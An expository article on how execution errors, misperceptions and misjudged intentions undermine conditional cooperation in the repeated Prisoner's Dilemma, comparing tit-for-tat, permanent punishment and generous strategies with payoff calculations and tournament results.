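# How Noise and Mistakes Break Down Conditional Cooperation Between Agents

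## The repeated dilemma and the kinds of error

Conditional cooperation is the policy of cooperating with another agent only if that agent has cooperated, or seems likely to. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it to explain how self-interested parties work together when nobody enforces their agreements. A conditional cooperator has to work out what the other side did, meant or will do, and it sometimes gets this wrong because a move misfires or an observer misreads it. The agent may then punish a partner that did nothing to deserve it, and the partner may punish back. Game theorists call such mistakes noise, and they have studied them mostly in one small game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

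### One round and many rounds

The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess against the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Without the story, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each receives a payoff:

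| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The payoffs can be any numbers with T > R > P > S, but these four are the most common in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than they would by cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, while mutual cooperation earns 3.

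In a single round, defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each player then earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

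Playing many rounds helps sustain cooperation only if the players do not know which round is the last. Suppose they know that there will be exactly 100. In round 100, their choices cannot affect later rounds, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then cannot affect what happens in round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom behave this way until the last few rounds. The reasoning no longer holds if the game continues after each round with some probability δ. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that such a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds. The same δ can serve as a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and the mathematics is nearly identical.

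John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, described a strategy that sustains cooperation in such a game: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. This is permanent punishment, or "grim trigger". Against it, a player who always cooperates expects 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 ever after, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

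δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation yields a total of 30 when δ = 0.9, compared with 14 for defection. At δ = 0.2 the totals are 3.75 and 5.25, and the threat fails because future rounds carry too little weight to deter defection.

Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Even without noise, though, a player can exploit its mildness by defecting, cooperating through one round of punishment, and then defecting again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is more profitable than steady cooperation when δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for instance, the alternating player expects about 7.8 against tit-for-tat, compared with 7.5 from steady cooperation, though permanent punishment would still deter defection.

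These conditions show when cooperation *can* be stable, not that it will happen. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, for any δ. Experiments suggest that the conditions still matter. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where no equilibrium supports cooperation, it declines to low levels as people gain experience. Their 2016 survey of a larger body of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, concluded that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium supports it.

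### Strategies as four numbers

Tit-for-tat and permanent punishment can both be written as memory-one strategies, a notation that makes noise easy to handle. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, so four probabilities describe it: the chance of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first in each pair. A fifth probability gives the chance of cooperating in the first round.

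| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permanent punishment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy in the last row needs only one round of memory because its own defection keeps the record from ever returning to CC, which holds only as long as nobody makes a mistake.

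If each move comes out wrong with probability ε, a player who meant to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − 2ε)p + ε. At ε = 0.01, tit-for-tat's cooperation probabilities change from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01. None of them is 0 or 1 any more, so every outcome can follow every other. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) states that, as a result, the long-run share of rounds spent in each outcome of an infinitely long game no longer depends on how the game began. Errors harm two tit-for-tat players because one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation.

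### Four ways to be wrong

The formula treats an error as a random event, which is enough for some questions. It is too crude for most questions about repair, because what an agent can do about a mistake depends on whether it knows the mistake happened. The table covers errors in the harmful direction, where cooperation turns into apparent or real defection. "Actor" means the agent whose move or program is in question.

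| Kind of error | What goes wrong | What the actor knows | What the other agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The actor chose C but did D, and both see D | That it slipped | That D happened, but not that it was a slip |
| Perception error | The actor did C, but the other saw D | What it did, but not what the other saw | Nothing is amiss, as far as it can tell |
| Misjudged intention | The other saw D correctly but is wrong about the reason | Its own reason, but not the other's verdict | Only its own mistaken verdict |
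| Misread program | The other predicted the actor's behaviour wrongly from its code | Nothing, unless it can read the other's reasoning | Nothing, unless the analysis visibly fails |

An execution error changes the payoffs. If two players both choose C but one plays D by mistake, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Execution errors don't have to affect both moves equally. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) models players who sometimes fail to cooperate when they intend to, for example because they lack the resources, but who always succeed when they intend to defect.

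Sources differ more than the table suggests on who notices such a slip. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write that errors of this kind usually become common knowledge. The economist Robert Sugden considered slips that are apparent to the player who makes them but hidden from the opponent, which is the version in the table. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, complained that the literature was ambiguous on this point, and in the tournament they describe, even the player who slips doesn't find out. If player 1 chooses C, noise turns it into D, and player 2 defects, the official outcome is (D, D), but player 1 believes it was (C, D). Sugden's player can atone for a slip by cooperating more afterwards, but a player in Au and Nau's tournament doesn't know there is anything to atone for, so results about contrite strategies in one setting need to be checked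 before they are applied to the other.

With a perception error the payoffs stay where they were and only somebody's record of events is false. Au and Nau use exactly this to separate the two kinds: a mistaken execution changes the outcome of the round, a mistaken perception does not. In the model of *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021), each player receives a private signal, good or bad, about the other's move, and an error may strike one player or both. Suppose that each misreads 5% of moves independently. Then exactly one of them is wrong in 9.5% of rounds, and from that round on the two remember different histories. (When all players receive the same signal, right or wrong, they at least share a mistake.)

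A player who cooperated and could see its exact payoff would spot a misperception at once, because it would receive 3 if the other player cooperated and 0 if the other defected. Perception errors therefore require payoffs that are hidden, delayed or inexact. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor modeled inexact payoffs by adding a random amount that averages zero. A player who cooperates with a defector receives S plus this amount and must infer the other's move from the total. If the random amount is 2, the payoff is 2, which is closer to the reward of 3 than to the sucker's payoff of 0, so the player mistakes the defection for cooperation.

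An agent can also see a move correctly but misjudge the reason for it. A partner's defection may have been a slip, a response to some earlier injury, or the start of an attempt to exploit, so the agent may punish an accident or excuse a deliberate defection. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) separated this error from the slip itself in an experiment. Cooperation rose when players could see what their partners had intended, even though the noise in people's actions remained. Many papers still use a single word for all these errors, but *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) uses "noise" only for random errors in carrying out a choice.

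Agents that can inspect each other's code before acting may misread a program and so be wrong about what another agent would do. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied programs that read and execute one another, and some pairs never reach a decision. If one program is written to match its opponent's move and the other to do the opposite, they may execute each other in an endless loop. A confident wrong prediction is worse than a loop, which is at least visible, because a one-round game provides no later evidence to correct the prediction.

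### Trembles that vanish and errors that stay

The literature uses "trembling hand" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Reinhard Selten introduced the phrase in 1975 to solve a problem about equilibria, not to study how often real players slip. A Nash equilibrium can depend on plans that would be foolish to carry out, as long as play never reaches the point where they apply. Selten had earlier proposed a remedy, now called subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Tit-for-tat generally fails this test. After a stray defection, a player who retaliates starts an alternation of 5 and 0, and would do better to ignore the defection whenever δ is above 2/3. Permanent punishment passes when δ is at least 0.5, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect forever.

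In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and proposed a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains the idea behind it: there is some nonzero probability, however small, that a player's act may differ from the player's decision. Such an error is called a tremble. An equilibrium passes the test if it is the limit of equilibria in games with trembles as the probability of trembling goes to zero. Weibull (2015) adds in *Lecture 4* that the players know they may tremble themselves.

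A small game illustrates the test. Row picks top or bottom, and Column picks left or right. If Column plays left, Row gets 10 either way; if Column plays right, Row gets 5 from top and 2 from bottom. Column much prefers left, and does best when Row plays bottom. Bottom and left together form a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by switching. But if Column plays right by mistake with probability ε, top earns Row 3ε more than bottom. Top is therefore better for any ε above zero, however small, so the equilibrium fails the test.

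The term "trembling hand" was later used in a different sense from Selten's. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) uses it for a player who errs at a fixed rate throughout the game. Errors at a fixed rate do damage by accumulating, which Selten's test excludes by design. When two players both use permanent punishment and each slips in 1% of rounds, about 83% of games end before anyone slips if the average length is ten rounds, but only about 5% do if it is a thousand. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the figure for the longer games to 99.8%. A long future makes cooperation worth protecting but also gives accidents more time to happen, and an equilibrium that survives vanishing trembles may be useless at an error rate of 1%.

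A persistent error rate can even change a strategy itself, for example by making permanent punishment reversible. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) reports simulations in which a learning program played against the memory-one form of permanent punishment. Without errors, the punishment was irreversible, and the learner also adopted permanent punishment, whether its discount factor was 0.9 or 0.2. With a 1% error rate in the opponent's moves, the learner with the 0.2 discount factor adopted constant defection instead. The punisher could now restore mutual cooperation by accidentally cooperating, so the learner experienced mutual cooperation often enough to learn the value of defecting from it.

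### Hard cases between software agents

Faults in real systems do not come with labels. Suppose two software agents trade data every day. Cooperating means sending a useful file, and defecting means withholding it.

Suppose one day's message is lost in transit. If it was only a receipt for a file that did arrive, the loss is a perception error, since the exchange took place and one record of it is wrong. If it was the file itself, the receiver went without, and the loss looks like an execution error by Au and Nau's criterion. It fits that category badly, though, because in the standard model a player who slips from C to D gets the temptation payoff, while this sender did all the work of cooperating and believes that it succeeded. The distinction is also unclear in simulations. In the Axelrod software library, which runs tournaments between strategies, noise flips a move after the player has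 delivered it, according to *Include noise* in the library's documentation. That flip can be classed as either an execution error or a transmission fault.

Asking for acknowledgements helps less than one might expect, because an acknowledgement can get lost too. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, reviewed in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), two players confirm a fact to each other through automated messages. After any finite number of messages, the chain of "she knows that I know that she knows" still ends somewhere, so the players lack common knowledge of the fact. In this game, that is enough to destroy an equilibrium that common knowledge would support.

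**A reply that times out** is different because the waiting agent knows that something is missing. It has no false observation until its own code records the missing reply as "defected", which is a perception error introduced by the designer. The cause may also lie with the other agent. If that agent ran out of computing time while trying to cooperate, it committed an execution error. If it stalled on purpose, it defected, and a partner that blames the network has misjudged its intention. The waiting agent cannot tell these cases apart.

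The effect of **a truncated log** depends on which lines are missing. If an agent slipped on Monday, its partner retaliated on Tuesday, and the log now begins on Tuesday, the agent sees the defection correctly but takes it for unprovoked aggression. It misjudges its partner's intention because of a memory fault, though this could also be called a delayed perception error, since the record of Monday is wrong. Truncation can also restore cooperation, because an agent that punishes defection permanently will cooperate again if its log loses the only recorded defection. Standard theory offers little help because it usually assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember what they have known and done. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) points out that a player who does not realise which action it took already violates that assumption. For slips, a modeller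 can avoid this problem by treating the intention as the player's move and letting chance alter the resulting action. This does not work for an agent that has lost its own log, because it has forgotten the intention too.

The most disputable case is **a model replaced after inspection**. One agent reads the other's program and correctly concludes that it will cooperate, but then faces a different program because the operator installed an update overnight. The reader's error was to assume that the program it had inspected was the one that would play. This could be classed as a misread program, since a prediction drawn from code turned out false, but the agent read the code correctly. The operator knows about the change, while the new model may have no information that its predecessor was inspected. If the operator made the swap deliberately, the word "error" hardly applies, and the case illustrates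 an old objection to cooperation among transparent agents, that a visible intention gives little assurance if its owner can still drop it. Danielson answered this objection by treating the strategy as a fixed algorithm that defines the player, but that answer fails if an operator can replace the algorithm overnight.

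## How one mistake spreads under strict reciprocity

Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate for the whole game if neither makes a mistake, but one mistaken defection is enough to end their cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate for 19 rounds, and then Alice defects by mistake.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | D (slip) | C | 5 | 0 |
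| 21 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 22 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 23 | C | D | 0 | 5 |

In round 21 Bob copies Alice's defection while Alice copies Bob's cooperation, and they keep swapping moves in every round after that. Axelrod called this an echo. Each player now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and neither strategy includes a rule that would end the pattern.

Only another error can stop Alice and Bob from taking turns defecting. Suppose it happens in round 24, when Alice is due to defect and Bob to cooperate. If Alice cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and continue to do so. If Bob defects by mistake, both defect and continue to do so, earning 1 point each per round. The two outcomes are equally likely. Only a further error can end the mutual defection, and it just returns them to taking turns defecting.

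At ε = 0.01, one of the two players makes a mistake about every 50 rounds. After a mistake interrupts cooperation, the pair spends an average of about 100 rounds taking turns defecting and 50 in mutual defection before cooperation returns, and each player loses about 150 points. The mistake itself lowers their combined score by only one point (5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3), so nearly all the loss comes from the response to it.

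Misreading a move has the same effect as a slip, because a tit-for-tat player responds only to the move it thinks the other player just made. If Alice cooperates in round 20 but Bob sees a defection, Bob defects in round 21, and the table is unchanged from there on. The calculations below therefore apply to both kinds of error, except that misreading can't affect the first round, so everything happens one round later.

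The echo is worse if the players take turns, as vampire bats do when they share food with hungry neighbours. Neill (2001) studied this version of the game in *Optimality Under Noise*. If Alice defects by mistake, Bob defects in response, Alice copies him on her next turn, and both keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake. Each player gets 1 a turn, instead of the 2.5 they would average by alternating between cooperation and defection.

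### Why the average falls to 2.25

The long-run result follows from who copies whom. In round 2, Bob copies Alice's move from round 1. In round 3, Alice copies Bob's move from round 2, and so on, forming a chain of copied moves that alternates between the players. Bob's first move starts a second chain. Each round contains one move from each chain, and the two chains never affect each other.

Each link is a faithful copy with probability 1 − ε and a reversed one with probability ε. Let p be the chance that a chain currently shows cooperation. One round later that chance is

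(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

which lies closer to one half than p did, by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Both players intend to cooperate at the start, so after t rounds with a possible error in each,

p = (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2.

Mutual cooperation requires both chains to show C. Since they are independent, its probability is p², or ((1 + (1 − 2ε)^t)/2)². At ε = 0.01, this is about 0.47 in round 50, so even if a pair began in full cooperation, at least one player is more likely than not to be defecting by then.

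As t grows, (1 − 2ε)^t approaches zero and p approaches one half. Each player then cooperates half the time, independently of the other, so all four outcomes are equally common. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The standard method for memory-one strategies gives the same answer. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes it using a four-by-four matrix of the chances of moving from each outcome in one round to each outcome in the next. For two tit-for-tat players at ε = 0.01, the chances of reaching mutual cooperation from CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.9801, 0.0099, 0.0099 and 0.0001. These add up to 1, as do the chances of reaching each of the other three outcomes, so if all four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Errors move the pair out of whatever loop its first moves led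 to after a number of rounds on the order of 1/ε, as Yi, Baek and Choi explain in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016).

The average payoff of 2.25 assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If only intended cooperation can fail, a chain that has turned to defection never turns back, and the average falls to 1. Otherwise, the average depends on the ratio of the two error rates. If cooperation misfires in 1% of cases and defection in only 0.1%, each chain shows cooperation one time in eleven in the long run, and the average payoff is about 1.26. Many real faults are similarly lopsided. For example, a crashed server fails to send files that its owner meant to share, but it rarely sends one that its owner meant to withhold.

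### A small error rate only takes longer

The long-run average payoff is the same for any error rate above zero. An error rate of one in a million leads to 2.25, just as one in ten does, while a rate of exactly zero gives 3 forever. Errors both break up cooperation and restore it, so making them rarer slows both processes equally and leaves the share of time spent in each outcome unchanged.

| Chance of mutual cooperation | Round 10 | Round 50 | Round 500 | Round 5,000 |
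|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 10%** | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **ε = 1%** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **ε = 0.1%** | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes early cooperation last about ten times as many rounds. In any particular round, the chance of cooperation rises smoothly towards 1 as errors become rarer. The jump from 3 to 2.25 appears only in the average over an infinitely long game, which no finite stretch of early cooperation can affect.

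Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, wrote that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels" and proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s*, explains that two tit-for-tat players in a noisy match earn what a player who tosses a coin would earn. The average score when both moves are random is 2.25. Glynatsi simulated matches at many noise levels, pairing tit-for-tat with a copy of itself and with a random player, and found that the scores agreed.

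That agreement holds only over enough rounds for mistakes to affect the average. The sample code uses 500 rounds and 10% noise, for which the formula above predicts an average of 2.26. At 0.1% noise, 500 rounds would still yield about 2.77, far better than random play. "No better than random" is therefore a fair description of two tit-for-tat players' long-run average, but not of their average in a short match with few mistakes.

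Impatience weakens the result in the same way as a short game, so one table covers both. The table shows the expected total payoff divided by the expected number of rounds for three values of δ.

| Average length (δ) | Tit-for-tat, ε = 0.1% | Tit-for-tat, ε = 1% | Permanent punishment, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds (0.9) | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.69 |
| 100 rounds (0.99) | 2.90 | 2.53 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 rounds (0.999) | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.12 |

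When two players both use tit-for-tat, their average score per round depends roughly on how many slips each can expect in one game. A 1% error rate over ten rounds and a 0.1% rate over a hundred both mean an expected 0.1 slips per player, and both give a score of 2.90. At a fixed error rate, a longer game therefore lowers their score per round, even though it strengthens the threat against deliberate defection.

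Two players who always cooperated, except for mistakes in 1% of their moves, would average 2.99 points per round, however long the game lasted. But a defector could easily exploit them, which is why players retaliate.

### Permanent punishment is more fragile

Under permanent punishment, the first error by either player ends cooperation for good, so there is no echo. The probability that neither player makes an error in a given round is (1 − ε)², so the first error occurs after about 1/(2ε) rounds on average, or 50 rounds at ε = 0.01. After that, each player earns little more than 1 per round.

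Two tit-for-tat players make their first error just as soon as two players who punish permanently, but they can return to cooperation afterward. With a 1% error rate, about 37% of pairs of either kind get through 50 rounds without a mistake. Among permanent punishers, only those pairs are still cooperating. Roughly another 10% of tit-for-tat pairs have broken down by then and returned to cooperation by chance, which brings their total to the 0.47 above.

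Two players using the memory-one form of permanent punishment can return to mutual cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. At ε = 0.01, that happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and another mistake usually ends the cooperation within 50 rounds. In the long run, the pair cooperates in about 0.5% of rounds, with an average payoff of 1.04 per round. Tit-for-tat averages 2.25 because one player's mistaken cooperation is enough to prompt the other to cooperate.

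### What the noisy tournaments found

Despite this weakness, tit-for-tat came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misperceive each choice. He describes the rerun in *The Robustness of Reciprocity*, the closing chapter of his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The players defected a good deal more, as expected, but tit-for-tat's win surprised him. His explanation was that tit-for-tat got into long echoes but another misperception often ended them, while many of the other entries forgave less and did not recover.

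Tit-for-tat did worse in later tournaments. Donninger's 1986 reruns, which Axelrod and Douglas Dion discussed in 1988, used more noise. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) include Donninger's among several later tournaments that tit-for-tat did not win.

The amount of noise can't be the whole explanation, because tit-for-tat has also done badly at 1% noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code for that tournament's 63 strategies running again. Without noise, tit-for-tat won, as it had in Axelrod's own run, though it came first in only 63% of 25,000 repetitions. They then reran the tournament with a 1% chance that each intended move would flip. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped from 1st place to 28th. The new winner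 had placed 47th in the original tournament.

This tests the strategies more than the people who wrote them. As Knight and colleagues point out, many entrants would have built in a way to handle errors if the rules had mentioned them. One entrant, Otto Borufsen, did so anyway. His strategy plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating defections, and it stayed in the top ten.

### Why the field matters so much

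A tournament score averages over many opponents, but the effect of noise on tit-for-tat depends heavily on the opponent. A mistake echoes only if the other player retaliates. With a 1% error rate, tit-for-tat's long-run average against a player who always cooperates is 3.01, compared with 3 without noise. The cooperator's mistaken defections lower tit-for-tat's score, but the cooperator doesn't respond to its retaliation. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat averages 1.02 instead of 1. Against another tit-for-tat player, its average drops from 3 to 2.25.

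In Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat's match against another tit-for-tat player was one of 15. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and with 1% misperception the two players could expect about 493 points each instead of 600. Spread over 15 matches, that loss lowers tit-for-tat's average score, which was 504 without noise, by only 7 points. Tit-for-tat would also have lost points against other entries that retaliated, but those entries would have lost points too, and rank depends only on relative scores.

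Rapoport and colleagues used the full table of scores from the first tournament, which had no noise, to trace tit-for-tat's lead to its matches against two difficult opponents. The eight best entries were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first, so they scored at or near 600 against one another. Their ranking depended largely on how they scored against two lower-ranked entries, those of Graaskamp and Downing. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each, while no other nice entry scored more than 433 against Graaskamp's. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice entries only against each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Noise in tit-for-tat's matches with its own copy therefore did little to threaten its lead.

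Entrants in the second tournament had read about tit-for-tat's first victory, and many submitted programs that resembled it or would cooperate well with something like it. Without noise, this field suited tit-for-tat very well. With noise, a large share of its matches probably resembled tit-for-tat against itself, the pairing it handles worst. That would help explain why, with a 1% error rate, it came first in the rerun of the first tournament but 28th in the rerun of the second. The two reruns also used different kinds of error, but that difference hardly matters for tit-for-tat.

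The same reasoning counts against tit-for-tat as a rule for everyone to adopt. In a mixed population, tit-for-tat players meet each other only some of the time. If everyone adopts the rule, every match is between two tit-for-tat players, and the average payoff for the whole population is 2.25.

Knight and colleagues also ran a much more varied contest, adding 209 newer strategies to the original 63. Even without noise, tit-for-tat fell from 1st place to 57th out of 272 in this larger field. It came 70th with 1% noise and 69th with 5%.

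## Forgiveness and its price

Two tit-for-tat players caught in an echo could end it if either of them cooperated once after a defection. Generous tit-for-tat does this with a fixed probability q. Like tit-for-tat, it always cooperates in the first round and after the other player cooperates. Written as four numbers, it is 1, q, 1, q. If q is 0, it is the same as tit-for-tat, and if q is 1, it always cooperates.

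A higher q ends echoes sooner, but it also reduces the punishment for opponents who defect to exploit the player. Finding the limit on q requires working out the most that any opponent could earn against the player.

### How much a player can safely forgive

Suppose the opponent knows q, and the game is long and free of errors. Steady cooperation earns the opponent R = 3 a round. Because the generous player looks only at the opponent's last move, the opponent need only compare this with defecting in every round and with alternating between defection and cooperation.

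An opponent who always defects meets cooperation with probability q and earns an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than cooperating as long as

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

An opponent who alternates is harder to deter. Its defections always follow a cooperation, so they always meet cooperation and earn T. In the next round it cooperates, earning R if the generous player forgives and S otherwise. Two rounds bring T + qR + (1 − q)S, which is 5 + 3q, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. Alternating doesn't pay as long as

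q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

To deter both plans, q must be at most the smaller of these numbers, which is 1/3 here. Other payoffs can change which number is smaller. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.5 instead of 1, the limit for constant defection would be the smaller one, at 0.2.

Impatience lowers the limit, because the punishment comes a round after the gain. With a discount factor δ, an opponent gains nothing by alternating as long as q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). The limit is 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3. Below δ = 2/3, even tit-for-tat can't deter an alternating opponent.

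### What forgiveness buys and what it costs

Now let each move go wrong with probability ε = 0.01, and set q = 1/3. The player cooperates with probability 0.99 after a cooperation and about 0.337 after a defection. When two such players meet, each responds only to the other's last move, so the long-run chance of cooperation p solves

p = 0.99p + 0.337(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.97. Each player earns about 2.97 a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. A slip now leads to about two further defections on average, where under tit-for-tat it leads to about a hundred.

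The table shows the results for other values of q, still with 1% errors.

| q | Each of two copies earns | A constant defector earns against one | The forgiver earns against that defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.36 | 0.69 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 0.53 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 2.99 | 4.94 | 0.04 |

A small amount of forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Raising forgiveness from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 points a round when two copies of the strategy play each other. Raising it further to 1/3 adds only 0.06, and it gives a constant defector another 0.90 points a round. So 1/3 is better treated as an upper limit than as a recommendation, and a player who expects many defectors and few errors has good reason to stay well below it.

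As errors become more frequent, forgiveness becomes more necessary but also riskier. In the next table, q is 1/3 in every column except the last, which gives the largest q that still deters deliberate defection at each error rate. The fourth column assumes a population of generous players and constant defectors in which everyone meets everyone equally often.

| Error rate | Each of two generous players earns | A constant defector earns against one | Share of generous players needed to outscore defectors | Largest safe q |
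|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.00 | 2.34 | 34% | 0.333 |
| 1% | 2.97 | 2.36 | 36% | 0.325 |
| 5% | 2.86 | 2.45 | 46% | 0.290 |
| 10% | 2.74 | 2.54 | 64% | 0.234 |

Errors lower the safe limit because they make each player's response depend less on what the other did. A player sometimes faces retaliation after cooperating or escapes it after defecting. Even at a 1% error rate, a q of 1/3 is slightly too generous, because an opponent who alternates earns 2.98, compared with 2.97 from cooperating.

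The share of defectors matters at least as much as the error rate. With a 1% error rate, strict tit-for-tat players outscore constant defectors even when only 1% of the population plays tit-for-tat, because they lose almost nothing to defectors and gain a good deal from each other. Generous players must make up 36% of the population to outscore defectors. But generosity can still earn conditional cooperators more. If they all use the same rule, they earn more by forgiving defections with probability q = 1/3 than by never forgiving (q = 0), until defectors make up about 69% of the population.

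### Counting defections instead of drawing lots

Tit-for-two-tats forgives by a fixed rule, defecting only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod sent it to prospective entrants in his first tournament as a sample program, and it would have won if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted it to the second tournament, where it came 24th.

The rule handles isolated mistakes almost perfectly. A single slip brings no reply at all. If one player slips twice in a row, the other defects once and both then return to cooperation, so there is no echo. It is also nearly as firm as tit-for-tat against a constant defector, which gets two free rounds and then almost nothing. Its weakness is an opponent who can count. Here are the averages with 1% errors and q = 1/3 for the generous player:

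| Rule | Each of two copies earns | A constant defector earns against it | An alternating opponent earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.07 | 2.49 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.36 | 2.98 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.99 | 1.11 | 3.93 |

Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating with an opponent that defects every other round, because that opponent never defects twice in a row except by mistake. As a result, tit-for-two-tats earns only about 1.5 points a round. Tester, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, defected in the first round and backed down if the other player ever retaliated. Otherwise it cooperated for two rounds and then defected every other round. Tester finished 46th, but it lowered the scores of the easygoing entries it met.

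Random forgiveness means an opponent can never count on defecting without retaliation. Even if the opponent knows q exactly, every defection carries a two-thirds chance of retaliation, regardless of earlier moves. The drawback is that the generous player keeps forgiving a constant defector long after the evidence is overwhelming. A counting rule retaliates against a constant defector but not against a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Neither approach does well against every opponent. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of noisy tournaments in general, found a sharp trade-off between how cooperative a strategy is and how hard it is to exploit.

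### What tournaments found

In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament to look for strategies that cope with noise better than tit-for-tat. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat performed rather poorly.

Generosity can raise a strategy's score even without noise. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a later tournament to Axelrod's second field, generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.33 came third with an average of 2.819, just ahead of tit-for-tat with 2.812. The winner, with 2.834, forgave more selectively. It always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, but after its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated itself and 1/4 if it had also defected.

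That winner is a zero-determinant strategy, which forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) calls such a strategy generous if its player falls further short of the mutual-cooperation payoff than the other player does. Here its player's shortfall is twice as large. Against a constant defector without errors, the strategy earns 0.78 and the defector 1.89, which are 2.22 and 1.11 below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. The defector would therefore earn more by cooperating.

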